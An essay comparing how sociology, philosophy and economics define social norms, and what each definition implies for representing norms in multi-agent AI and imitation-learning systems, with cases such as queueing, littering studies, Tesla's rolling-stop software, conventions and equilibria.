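# Definitions of Norms in Sociology, Philosophy and Economics, and the Choice of Norm Representation in Multi-Agent AI

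## What "norm" means in three disciplines

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies, such as how close to stand to a stranger, whom to tip and what to wear to a funeral. Most have no author or written text, and ordinary people enforce them, whereas officials enforce laws. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have each built theories of how such rules arise and why people keep them. Computer scientists have drawn on all three disciplines to organise multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots share an environment and affect one another.

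The theories do not share a definition, though. The sociologists Michael Hechter and Karl-Dieter Opp brought the disciplines together in a 2001 edited volume and reported that the concept "clearly means different things to different scholars". An everyday case shows how much the meanings differ.

### What makes queueing a norm

Defining a norm as anything nearly everyone does, such as waiting in line at a ticket window, makes norms easy to observe, but the definition is too broad. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) borrows a counterexample from research on animals: in a dry landscape, every animal may drink at the same water source, and the landscape alone explains why. *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of tooth brushing, a habit people keep whether or not they expect others to share it.

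People may queue because it is in their own interest, a possibility economists study with game theory. A game is any situation in which several people make choices and the result for each depends on what the others choose. A payoff is a number for how good the result is for one player, and a strategy is a player's plan of what to do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) models the queue as a game in which each customer decides whether to cut in, and customers who face an intruder decide whether to allow it. If the customers play only once, first come, first served is the only order of service that can arise in equilibrium, and everyone turns intruders away. If the same customers keep coming back and care enough about future visits, they can also sustain an arrangement in which people with urgent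 business go ahead. Customers give way because they may have urgent business themselves another time, and the threat of a return to strict first come, first served deters abuse.

Nobody in this model cares about fairness, but some real people object to queue-jumpers who don't delay them. In the 1980s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues sent helpers into more than a hundred lines in New York to say that they would like to get in. When there was a lone intruder, the person directly behind objected 36.4 per cent of the time, and the person directly in front, who lost nothing, objected 22.7 per cent of the time. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) reproduces these figures. For *Queuing Among U2 Fans* (2008), Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco presented stories of line-pushing to fans waiting overnight for places near the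 stage. According to the British Psychological Society, the fans said that someone pushing in behind them would upset them just as much as someone pushing in ahead.

This does not fully rule out self-interest. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco themselves suggest that the fans may fear that if one intruder succeeds, the whole queue will be at risk, including their own place. And in one version of Allon and Hanany's model, customers punish a cheat who has not harmed them, because punishment spreads word of the cheating.

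Punishment may instead be what makes it a norm, but then it is unclear how much punishment is needed. Milgram's helpers met spoken objections in about 21 per cent of the lines and physical ones in about 10 per cent, so many intrusions must have passed without a word, in lines we would still call orderly. It is also odd that strangers object at all, because theories of informal order usually rely on close-knit groups, whose members can punish a cheat later. Fagundes (2017), in *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line*, points out that people in a queue will probably never meet again. He explains their objections by arguing that most people are strong reciprocators, who cooperate with those who cooperate and punish cheats out of proportion to the offence.

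One remaining possibility is that people queue because each expects the others to queue and believes that the others expect the same in return. The other is that queueing is right because whoever has waited longest deserves service first. The psychologist Leon Mann described the rule in roughly those terms in 1969. On the second view, queueing would still be right in a city where everybody pushed.

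### Two ways of sorting the answers

In 1965 the sociologist Jack Gibbs proposed classifying norms along three dimensions instead of treating one as essential. Collective evaluation is a shared judgement of what people ought to do. Collective expectation is a shared prediction of what they will do. Reactions are what others do in response to the behaviour, including attempts to punish it. Combining these gave him nineteen types of norm, four of which may have no real instances. An ordinary queue has all three features, which is probably why nobody disputes calling it a norm. A crush at the doors of a rush-hour train may have only collective expectation, since everybody expects it but few approve and hardly anyone reacts.

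Hechter and Opp make a simpler division. They found that some authors use "norm" to mean something people believe they ought to do, whatever the consequences for themselves. Their example of such an "oughtness norm" is the duel, in which a man was prepared to die for his honour. Other authors mean a regularity that creates expectations but no moral obligation, and that people recognise by the consequences of departing from it. Their example is a police stop, where officers expect respectful behaviour and are likely to use force against someone who runs or reaches for a pocket.

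A person who has internalized an oughtness norm feels guilt or shame about breaking it even when nobody is watching, whereas a regularity norm constrains people only where others can detect a breach. Hechter and Opp conclude that oughtness norms control behaviour better. They add that without a common definition there can be little agreement on how to measure norms.

The division is useful but coarse, because their regularity norm combines a pattern of behaviour, an expectation and a penalty, whereas Gibbs kept expectation and reaction apart. The distinction matters to anyone writing software, since a prediction about other agents and a penalty from them are different quantities.

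### Three traditions, and where they cross

Sociologists began studying norms to explain social order. In 1893, Émile Durkheim argued that norms make exchange between strangers possible, and he used the term anomie for the condition of a society whose norms contradict one another or change too fast. Talcott Parsons took up the problem of order in the 1930s. He defined a norm as a description of a course of action that people regard as desirable, together with an injunction to follow it in future. He argued that self-seeking individuals obey norms because they have internalised them. Children absorb their society's shared values from parents and others close to them until conforming becomes a need of their own and external punishment is no longer necessary.

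The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws three testable predictions from this theory. Norms should change slowly, and only through intensive contact. People's beliefs about what is right should match their actions. Once someone has internalised a norm, their expectations about other people should not affect whether they follow it.

The evidence counts against all of these claims. In 1934 Richard LaPiere reported that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, but that people behaved tolerantly towards actual Chinese people. Warner and DeFleur found in 1969 that discrimination depended mainly on what people thought society demanded, rather than on what they personally thought right. New norms also form quickly among strangers. Many of the older studies did not separate people's own moral beliefs from their beliefs about what others think right, so the mismatch between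 belief and action may arise partly because researchers measured the wrong belief. Even so, the theory at best explains only moral norms, which people follow unconditionally. Sociologists have since produced many other theories of norms, but Bell and Cox (2015) complain that researchers have developed the theories in far more detail than the tests.

Parsons took a society's norms as given, whereas philosophers have mostly tried to explain how norms arise from people's interactions. Using game theory, David Lewis analysed conventions as regularities that rest on mutual expectations, and Cristina Bicchieri analysed social norms as depending on what people expect others to do and to approve of. Another line of philosophy starts from correctness. *Technohybridism* (2026), an essay on how AI systems shape the use of words, restates that approach's central point, which is that a use is not correct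 just because it is frequent, and that no finite record of past behaviour settles by itself what would count as going on in the same way.

Economists took up norms late, when they needed to explain why people cooperate, join collective actions and keep order more than a theory of rational egoists predicts. Their definitions vary. *Revisiting the norm concept in relational governance*, a marketing paper that collects definitions by discipline, takes its example from economics from Jon Elster, who describes norms as shared prescriptive rules sustained partly by approval and disapproval. The same paper quotes Opp for a definition that economists often use, in which a norm exists only if there is some probability that others will punish non-conformity. Allon and Hanany follow an economic tradition in which a norm consists of a standard of behaviour and a rule for what happens after a violation,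 which together must form an equilibrium.

So readers cannot infer an author's definition from the author's discipline. The sociologist James Coleman defined norms by sanctions, the penalties and rewards that others attach to breaking or keeping a rule. The philosophers Lewis and Bicchieri use the economists' mathematics. Elster, who serves as the example for economics, is a philosopher and political theorist.

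*Mapping the Social-Norms Literature* (Legros and Cislaghi, 2020) compares 22 reviews of a theoretical literature that its abstract calls "at times contradictory". Six of the reviews concentrate on theories that place norms inside individuals, as beliefs or emotions, and ten favour theories that treat norms as a force outside the person. The reviews also differ on how a group's norm comes to affect what a person does. It may inform people about what works, influence them through the rewards and penalties they expect, or become an obligation they feel as their own. Legros and Cislaghi regard these routes as overlapping, which seems right for the queue, where a tourist may join because that is evidently how to get a ticket, next to a local who would be ashamed to do anything else.

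### Descriptive norm, prescriptive norm, average behaviour

Using separate names for three senses of "norm" removes much of the confusion. A descriptive norm is what members of a group commonly do, or what people believe they commonly do. A prescriptive norm is what members ought to do, by some standard. Average behaviour is a statistic of observed actions, such as the mean or the most frequent action. Researchers in communication and psychology also use the term "injunctive norms", which Chung and Rimal define as people's understanding of what others expect them to do. An injunctive norm is narrower than a prescriptive norm, since others can expect something wrong.

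Leon Mann's queue data show that descriptive and prescriptive norms can differ. One morning in August 1967, his team interviewed 216 people in the lines for the last tickets at a Melbourne stadium. Many belonged to shift systems, in which one person could hold up to four places while the others were away. In the figures that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, 39 per cent of those interviewed near the front belonged to such a system, but only 25 per cent thought place-keeping permissible. Further back, 23 per cent belonged to one and 35 per cent thought it permissible. An observer who inferred approval from conduct would have overestimated it near the front and underestimated it further back.

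A prescriptive norm can persist with no visible compliance. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik of Uganda hunted alone so that nobody could call on them to share. An observer would have counted almost no shared meals, but the hunters' behaviour makes sense only if the duty to share was still in force.

Average behaviour also differs from a descriptive norm, because people can be mistaken about what others do. In a study from the same year, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A mean can also describe something that nobody does. If half of all newcomers go to the end of a ten-person line and half push in at the front, the average newcomer enters around the middle, although nobody enters there.

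### What a program has to store

People can queue without deciding which of these meanings they have in mind, but a programmer who wants a robot to queue has to give it a definite representation of the norm. A reward is a number that a learning agent receives as it acts, and training pushes the agent to maximize the total. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Policy and reward roughly correspond to a player's strategy and payoff in game theory.

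Designers of multi-agent systems have represented norms in very different ways. Anagnou and Salge report that much of the older work on simulated societies counts a norm as having emerged once a set share of the agents has adopted a behaviour, with the share ranging from 35 to 100 per cent depending on the author. Such systems record how common a behaviour is. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis that gives queueing as an example of a social norm, writes norms as formulas of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The formula $O(p \mid q)$ means that $p$ is obligatory whenever $q$ holds, regardless of how many agents ignore it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes norms as standards supported by shared expectations, while *Reading the Room* (2026), on language models that have to learn a group's rules, treats norms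 as equilibria.

Sometimes one simulation uses more than one meaning of "norm". *Noe* (2021) compares societies of simulated agents that line up for food. In the obedient society, agents always follow the norm, so queueing works like a law of nature. In the sanctioning society, agents may jump the line, but they consider how keeping and breaking the norm turned out before, and other agents reward or punish them.

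Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put the choice into a single line of arithmetic. Their benchmark drops a newcomer into a small simulated community with a hidden norm, and 16 of its 50 norms are queueing conventions, some of them deliberately odd, such as a line that has to zigzag. The norm labels each move as permissible or not. An impermissible move remains physically possible but draws a public sanction, and the newcomer's reward is

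$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\omega,$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for getting on with its errand, $\omega$ is 1 if the community has just sanctioned it and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. How many others keep to the line appears nowhere in the formula. If most of the crowd began to push in, an agent that stored a frequency would learn to push too. In NormGym the label would stay the same, and so would the penalty.

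## Norms as what most people do

In the simplest sense of the word, a norm is whatever most members of a group do in a given situation. An agent that stores how often others wait or push in relies on this meaning. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) uses it to review simulated societies, defining a norm as "behaviour that is common in a society". A programmer still has to choose how to measure what is common, and the obvious measures give different results.

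### Mean, mode and majority

Let $p(a \mid s)$ be the share of a group that takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The norm could be the mean action, the mode (the most frequent action), or any action whose share reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{mean} = \sum_a a\,p(a \mid s), \qquad \text{mode} = \arg\max_a\, p(a \mid s), \qquad \text{majority: } p(a \mid s) \ge \tau.$$

Suppose half the drivers on a road go at 40 miles an hour and half at 60. The mean is 50, a speed nobody drives, and 40 and 60 tie for the mode. The road has no norm if a norm requires at least 90 per cent of drivers to go at the same speed, but it has two if the threshold is 50 per cent.

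The mode can also change much more than the mean when a few people change their behavior. If 51 drivers out of 100 go at 40 and 49 go at 60, the mode is 40 and the mean is 49.8. If two of the slower drivers speed up to 60, the mode becomes 60, while the mean rises only to 50.2. A mean also makes sense only for quantities, whereas any kind of action can have a mode.

People may be mistaken about any of these facts, as the landlords were about one another. Chung and Rimal therefore call the actual prevalence of a behaviour the collective norm. A person deciding what to do can rely only on a belief about that prevalence, so experimenters who want to change behaviour have to change how common people believe it is.

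### Litter on the floor

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, used littering to separate the descriptive norm, meaning what most people do, from the injunctive norm, meaning what most people approve or disapprove of. On their account, a descriptive norm motivates people by suggesting what is sensible, and an injunctive norm by the prospect of social sanctions. Each affects behaviour mainly when something draws attention to it. Littering suited their purpose because disapproval of it is widespread, while the amount of litter varies from place to place.

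In the first of five field experiments, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital garage and found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with rubbish. On the way to the car, some people saw a stranger drop a handbill, and others saw the stranger merely walk past. The percentages who then dropped their own handbill were:

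| | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger walked past | 14 | 32 |
| Stranger dropped a handbill | 6 | 54 |

When the stranger littered, littering by others rose on the dirty floor and fell on the clean one. If people had simply copied the stranger, it would have risen on both. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the stranger had drawn attention to the floor, and so to what most earlier visitors had done. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

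They looked for the same drop in littering in two more places. On a path in an amusement park, 18 per cent of visitors littered when the path was clean, 10 per cent when it held a single handbill, and about 40 per cent when it held the most handbills. In a student dormitory with 484 residents, the littering rate was 10.7 per cent with a clean floor, 3.6 per cent with one conspicuous piece of watermelon rind on the floor, and 26.7 per cent with a fully littered floor. The dormitory result was significant.

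This part of the work has not replicated well. In *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct*, Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) reported two field experiments and one online experiment, with 1,798 participants in all. People again littered less in clean places than in littered ones, but a single piece of litter led to as much littering as a floor covered in it. Volker (2017) tested in 84 field experiments whether signs of disorder trigger littering and other antisocial behaviour, and found a smaller effect than earlier researchers had reported. What others seem to do therefore influences people, but less than the original percentages suggest, and the theory about attention now has less support.

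An experiment that matters more for the definition of a norm began by accident on a windy day in the garage, when litter blew against a wall as if someone had swept it there and almost nobody added to it. Cialdini and colleagues then deliberately scattered litter or swept the same litter into three piles. When a stranger dropped a handbill, 45 per cent of people littered among the scattered rubbish and 18 per cent near the piles. When the stranger only walked past, the figures were 33 and 29 per cent. A count of earlier litterers would be the same in both conditions and would predict no difference, but the piles were also a sign that somebody disapproved of littering.

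The researchers themselves suggest another explanation, that a person who drops paper beside neat piles may look so unpleasant that onlookers want to behave differently. So they ran a final experiment without a litterer, leaving handbills on the cars of 259 library visitors. Ten per cent of those whose handbill asked them not to litter threw it down, compared with 25 per cent of those whose handbill recommended an art museum. Messages about recycling, switching off lights and voting produced rates in between, which were lower the closer students had rated the topic to the rule against littering. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, a 1993 follow-up, found that reminders of disapproval reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, whereas reminders of what others do had a much less general effect. But Dear-Ferguson (2025), which showed people videos of various sites online,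 found that an anti-littering sign did not change their perception of either norm.

### What people call normal

If a designer asked people what is normal instead of counting what people do, the answers would measure something different. In *Normality* (2016), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about twenty quantities. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal. For hours of television a day, the estimated average was 4.00, the ideal 2.34 and the normal amount 3.03. For lies told in a week, the figures were 24.25, 2.75 and 8.43. In fourteen of the twenty cases, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal.

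The ideal influences judgments of what is normal more in some cases than in others. People thought that doctors run about 18 minutes late on average and should ideally run 4 minutes late, but they put the normal delay at slightly over 18 minutes. Each figure is also a mean of roughly thirty people's answers. If some participants took "normal" to mean average and others took it to mean ideal, the mean would fall between the two even if nobody had blended them. Keller argues in *A new ‘normal’* that the word has separate statistical and normative senses.

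Bear and Knobe's last study is relevant to this objection because each participant gave a single answer. They showed 302 people a hundred pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", each with a grade for how well it worked. The average length and the best length varied independently. Participants then adjusted a slider until the picture showed a normal stagnar or, in a control group, an average one. Both lengths influenced the "normal" answers, and 47 per cent of those answers lay between the two, compared with the third expected by chance. In the control group, the best length did not pull answers towards it. Some people therefore seem to blend the average with the ideal, but about half of the "normal" answers fell outside the range, and the two lengths together explained only 15 per cent of the variation.

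Engineers who ask people to mark clips of "normal driving" will therefore collect a mixture of what drivers do and what the labellers think drivers should do, whereas recording speeds will capture only what drivers do.

### Copying as a way of storing a norm

The natural representation of a descriptive norm is the distribution $p(a \mid s)$ itself, and an agent can learn it by imitation. If the same situations recur often enough, counting is sufficient:

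$$\hat{p}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times that somebody faced situation $s$ and $n(s,a)$ the number of times that the person then did $a$. Real traffic never repeats exactly, so engineers train a neural network to generalise across similar situations. The network's output is a policy $\pi_w(a \mid s)$, and training adjusts its parameters $w$ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible. In symbols, training maximises $\sum_i \log \pi_w(a_i \mid s_i)$ over the recorded pairs of situation and action.

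The choice between mean and mode also arises when a network is trained to copy human drivers. On the road where half the drivers go at 40 and half at 60, a network that outputs a single speed, trained to minimise the squared error, will output 50. A network that outputs a distribution will give 40 and 60 equal probability, but the car still has to pick one. If it draws a new speed at random every few minutes, it will switch back and forth, which no human driver on that road does. If it always takes the more probable action, a 51 per cent majority among people becomes 100 per cent among the cars that copy them. With enough of those cars on the road, the next recordings will show a much stronger norm than the original drivers had.

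In most simulations of norm emergence, the norm is not part of the agents. Morris-Martin and colleagues call this an implicit representation. Agents copy a neighbour's strategy or learn from their own payoffs, and the researcher identifies a norm in the resulting behaviour. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, likewise say that social simulation models contain no explicit norms and that researchers interpret the normal behaviour they observe as the norm. Morris-Martin and colleagues doubt whether this should be called a norm, since the agents know only that one action is popular or has the highest payoff.

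### How many agents make a norm

A 2011 survey by Savarimuthu and Cranefield reports that researchers declare a norm to have emerged when anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent of the population follows it. In the later review by Morris-Martin and colleagues, the usual threshold is 90 per cent. A few authors require everyone to follow the norm. One group requires only that an action have more followers than any other, which with five competing actions could mean 21 per cent of the population.

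Researchers set these thresholds by convention, and crossing one changes nothing for the agents. Two authors can therefore disagree about whether the same simulation run contains a norm. A population average can also hide local agreement. When several actions have equal payoffs and agents meet mostly within small communities, each community may settle on its own action. Every agent is then surrounded mostly by others who act as it does, even though no action comes near 90 per cent overall.

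Duration is another gap, as Morris-Martin and colleagues found little or no discussion of how long a share has to persist. If 92 per cent of agents follow a behaviour in round 500 of a simulation but only 60 per cent follow it in round 600, whether the simulation has produced a norm can depend on when the researcher stops it.

Popularity can also be manipulated. In one line of work covered by the review, designers inserted "norm entrepreneurs", agents that keep to one strategy and recommend it to others. Once these agents reached about 30 per cent of the population, the whole group adopted their norm, even if it had previously followed another. The reviewers point out that somebody could use such agents to undermine a society. An agent that judges norms only by how common they are has no grounds for resisting them.

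### Habits and evaded duties

The definition also misclassifies some cases. Tooth brushing passes any threshold, although it does not depend on what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with rules of fair pay. Someone who expects an employer to pay by seniority will not ask for a salary that reflects their education. Expectations about others explain this behavior, but a frequency table does not record them. A threshold also could not distinguish a language model that goes along with the majority from one that would have given the same answer alone.

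Mellema and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. Pedestrians on a crowded street keep to the right to avoid bumping into one another. If keeping right later becomes a social norm, some people will do it even in the middle of the night on an empty street. Recordings made at noon look the same under either explanation, so an observer would need to look at the rare situations in which the practical reason is absent.

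Evaded norms are harder to learn, because people avoid the situations in which they apply. An imitator trained on records of Turnbull's Ik hunters, who went out alone to avoid having to share, would learn to hunt alone. For the situation in which a hunter has meat and a neighbour is watching, $n(s)$ would be close to zero, and the formula would divide one near-zero number by another. The agent would therefore have no usable estimate for the situation in which the duty to share applies. More recordings of the same kind would not help, since the hunters' avoidance keeps that situation out of the data.

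### The rolling stop

Imitation can fail even with plentiful data if what most people do is against the law. American drivers must stop completely at an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, but many roll through at walking pace when nobody is coming. In October 2020 Tesla released software that did the same, as part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise.

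According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the feature let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping if seven conditions held. The driver had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop and already travelling below 5.6 miles an hour. It had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

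Tesla met with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the feature in all 53,822 affected vehicles through a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, but NHTSA warned that failing to stop at a stop sign can raise the risk of a crash.

Suppose the law requires every driver to stop at a quiet junction, but 70 drivers in 100 roll through at 4 miles an hour and 30 stop. The mode is to roll through, which is illegal. The mean of the drivers' lowest speeds is 2.8 miles an hour, which is also illegal. If a norm is what at least 50 per cent of drivers do, rolling through is the norm, but if the threshold is 90 per cent, there is no norm. A car that samples from the distribution of behaviour obeys the law three times in ten. The law would still require a stop if all 100 drivers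 rolled through.

The blogger brad (2022), in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, called the regulator's intervention a very bad new power. He pointed out that many countries rarely use stop signs, preferring yield signs and roundabouts, and have better safety records than the United States. He may be right about the signs, but his argument is about what the rule should be. The share of drivers who roll through stop signs can't settle that question, because a high share is consistent with both a pointless law and careless driving.

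Tesla could remove the rolling stop easily because its engineers had written it as a separate function with a list of conditions. Its newer software has fewer parts that can be removed this way. Tesla's *Article 39*, an undated submission for approval in Europe, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and calls this approach incompatible with traditional rule-based regulation. According to Carrier Management (2026), Tesla employs people to annotate examples of good and bad driving. If those labels determine what the network copies, its standard is no longer what most drivers do, because the choice of data reflects somebody's view of what they ought to do. Former labellers also said that the system had recently still struggled to stop for school buses loading or unloading children.

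In its European submission, Tesla openly appeals to common behaviour on speed. It asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. As evidence, it offers 708 randomly selected samples in which the system had gone over the limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car was at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it. The argument has some merit, since a car much slower than those around it can be a hazard. But the comparison takes the other drivers as the standard, so it cannot show that their speed was safe. As more of the surrounding cars run the same software, the system will also increasingly be compared with itself.

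Other recent cases look more like errors than faithful copying. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints about Full Self-Driving, which allege, among other things, that cars drove through red lights and into oncoming lanes. Most human drivers do neither. Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged. Better perception or more examples of ordinary driving might remedy failures like these.

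NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in those zones. The petition links to three videos and involves no reported crashes. The agency opened a review on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to grant it. If the allegation is true, the remedy depends on how people drive past the same schools. If most of them keep to the limit, the taxis have learned badly and more training footage should help. But if most of them speed, a good imitator would speed too, and more footage would only make it do so more reliably.

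## Norms as equilibria of games

Many philosophers and economists define a norm as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that persists because nobody gains by departing from it alone. For example, a record of how people drive in France would show that nearly everyone keeps to the right, but not why. The obvious explanation is that each driver keeps right because the others do, and would risk a crash by switching.

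### Lewis's definition of convention

David Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in more than one way and everyone gains if they do. For example, two friends want to eat together at one of two restaurants, do not mind which, and cannot contact each other. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium.

Lewis thought of a convention as a solution to such a problem that keeps itself going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces his definition from 1969, which concerns a regularity $R$ in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. $R$ is a convention if and only if five things are true whenever the situation arises, and the population has common knowledge of them:

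1. All members of the population follow $R$.
2. Each of them expects the rest to follow it too.
3. They all rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If all but at most one person conform to $R$, everyone prefers that the last person conform too.
5. Some other regularity $R'$, which nobody could follow at the same time as $R$, would have the same support if all but at most one person followed it.

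The first clause requires a very strict descriptive norm, though Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions. The second adds the expectation that others will conform, which a frequency table does not record. The third limits conventions to people whose interests roughly coincide.

The fourth clause of Lewis's definition requires more than a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver wants to switch sides. Each driver must also want every other driver to keep right. A queue may fail this test, since someone at the back who could push in unnoticed would prefer to do so while everyone else waits their turn. The fifth clause requires conventions to be arbitrary. Tooth brushing fails it because people would not want to stop even if everyone else had stopped.

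Common knowledge means that everyone knows the five clauses, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. This is a demanding condition for people, and even more so for software. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems conventional, although they would deny the fifth clause. Burge concluded that alternatives must exist in the situation, but that the participants need not know of them. His version is easier to apply to simple programs, which may have no beliefs about alternatives.

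### When interests conflict

Lewis's third and fourth clauses leave out many situations in which people want different things. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit treated norms as possible solutions to three kinds of problem: coordination, the prisoner's dilemma, and inequality between a favoured and a disfavoured party.

Her account of coordination is close to Lewis's. People who face the same problem repeatedly tend to find a solution, which becomes a norm, while an authority may need to issue a norm for a new problem. She adds that social pressure supports the established solution, making it slightly more rewarding. In *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of her book, Sunstein (2016) thinks "slightly" understates how much strong pressure can add.

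The prisoner's dilemma is harder. In the version that Villatoro, in *A Taxonomy of Social Norms*, uses, two players each cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium if the game is played once, although both players would do better if both cooperated. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is soldiers who must each choose whether to fight or desert. She argued that people in this position need a norm "backed by appropriate sanctions", and that honour can have the same effect once they have internalised it.

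In *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, Piper (1988) objected that such a norm does not solve the dilemma. If the players are wholly self-interested, nothing in the game gives them a reason to cooperate, and an agreement to cooperate only raises the same dilemma about whether to keep it. If honour already motivates them, they were never in the dilemma. Piper seems to be right about a game played once, so a program that searches this matrix for equilibria will never return mutual cooperation.

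Cooperation can become an equilibrium if the players may meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that both players cooperate until somebody defects, after which both defect for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 points a round. A player who defects gets 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

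But constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. A norm may also change what people prefer, in which case they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma.

### How villages settle on a share of the crop

The economist H. Peyton Young worked mainly on the choice among equilibria. *The Economics of Convention* (Young 1996) defines a convention as the equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has more than one. Young points out that without a convention, two drivers meeting on a road would have to get out and negotiate.

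In Young's account, conventions often form as precedents accumulate. A player considers how others acted in past encounters. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the player chooses a best reply, meaning the action with the highest payoff if others go on as before, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the player acts at random. An established convention usually persists under this process, but occasionally enough random choices coincide to shift the group to another.

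How often mistakes by some drivers lead others to switch sides depends heavily on how many encounters drivers remember. Suppose everyone keeps right except for one driver in a hundred, who goes left by mistake. A driver who remembers only the last encounter switches if it was with a left-hand driver, which has a probability of 1 per cent. A driver who remembers ten encounters switches only if at least six were with left-hand drivers, which has a probability of about two in ten billion.

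If precedent decides, people within a group should act alike, and similar groups should differ. Young found this pattern in sharecropping, in which a farmer pays for the use of land with part of the harvest. His evidence, as reported by Anagnou and Salge, is survey data on more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even where soil, rainfall and the size of holdings were similar.

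Landlords and tenants have good economic reasons to share a crop. Sharing spreads the risk of a bad harvest, and the economist George Akerlof argued that a fixed wage would give the worker no incentive to do more than the minimum. Neither reason favours a half over three-fifths. Suppose that landlord and tenant each name a share, and there is no deal if the shares add up to more than the whole crop. Where landlords always ask for half, a tenant who asks for three-fifths gets no land, and a tenant who asks for two-fifths gives away a tenth of the harvest. Almost any other split would be stable for the same reason.

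*The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2000) adds that in almost all accounts, from rich and poor countries, the shares are simple fractions such as one-half or two-thirds. They respond only weakly to land quality, wages and risk. Unmeasured differences between villages might explain some of the variation but would hardly explain such round numbers. However, sharecropping is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because landlord and tenant want opposite things, which his third clause excludes.

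### Traffic lights and institutions

Some equilibria depend on a signal that everyone can see. Suppose two drivers reach a crossroads at the same moment, with these payoffs:

| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Wait | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If nothing distinguishes the drivers, then in the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each goes with probability 2/13. They crash about once in 42 meetings, and each averages 0.15 points. A traffic light can instead show one driver green and the other red, with each getting green half the time. The driver facing red expects the other to go, and so prefers waiting (1 point) to going (−10). The driver facing green expects the other to wait, and so prefers going (2 points) to waiting (0). Nobody crashes, and each driver averages 1.5 points. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because the players act on signals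 from a common source, and no player gains by ignoring their own signal while the others follow theirs.

The philosopher Francesco Guala used correlated equilibria in 2016 to define institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he combines two older views, that institutions are rules and that they are equilibria. "Stop on red" is a rule that people can teach, and it guides drivers at junctions they have never seen. They have reason to obey it when others do, because obeying is an equilibrium. Stopping on green would have worked equally well, so the rule is one of several possible correlated equilibria. In a queue, the order of arrival can coordinate people as the light coordinates drivers.

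### What the agent stores, and who chooses it

To represent a norm in this way, a programmer needs a payoff matrix and a method of selecting one equilibrium from it. If $u_i$ is the payoff to agent $i$, the selected actions $a^*$ have to satisfy

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } a_i,$$

where $a_{-i}^*$ stands for what all the other agents do. Often several sets of actions pass this test, so the selection method carries much of the content of the norm.

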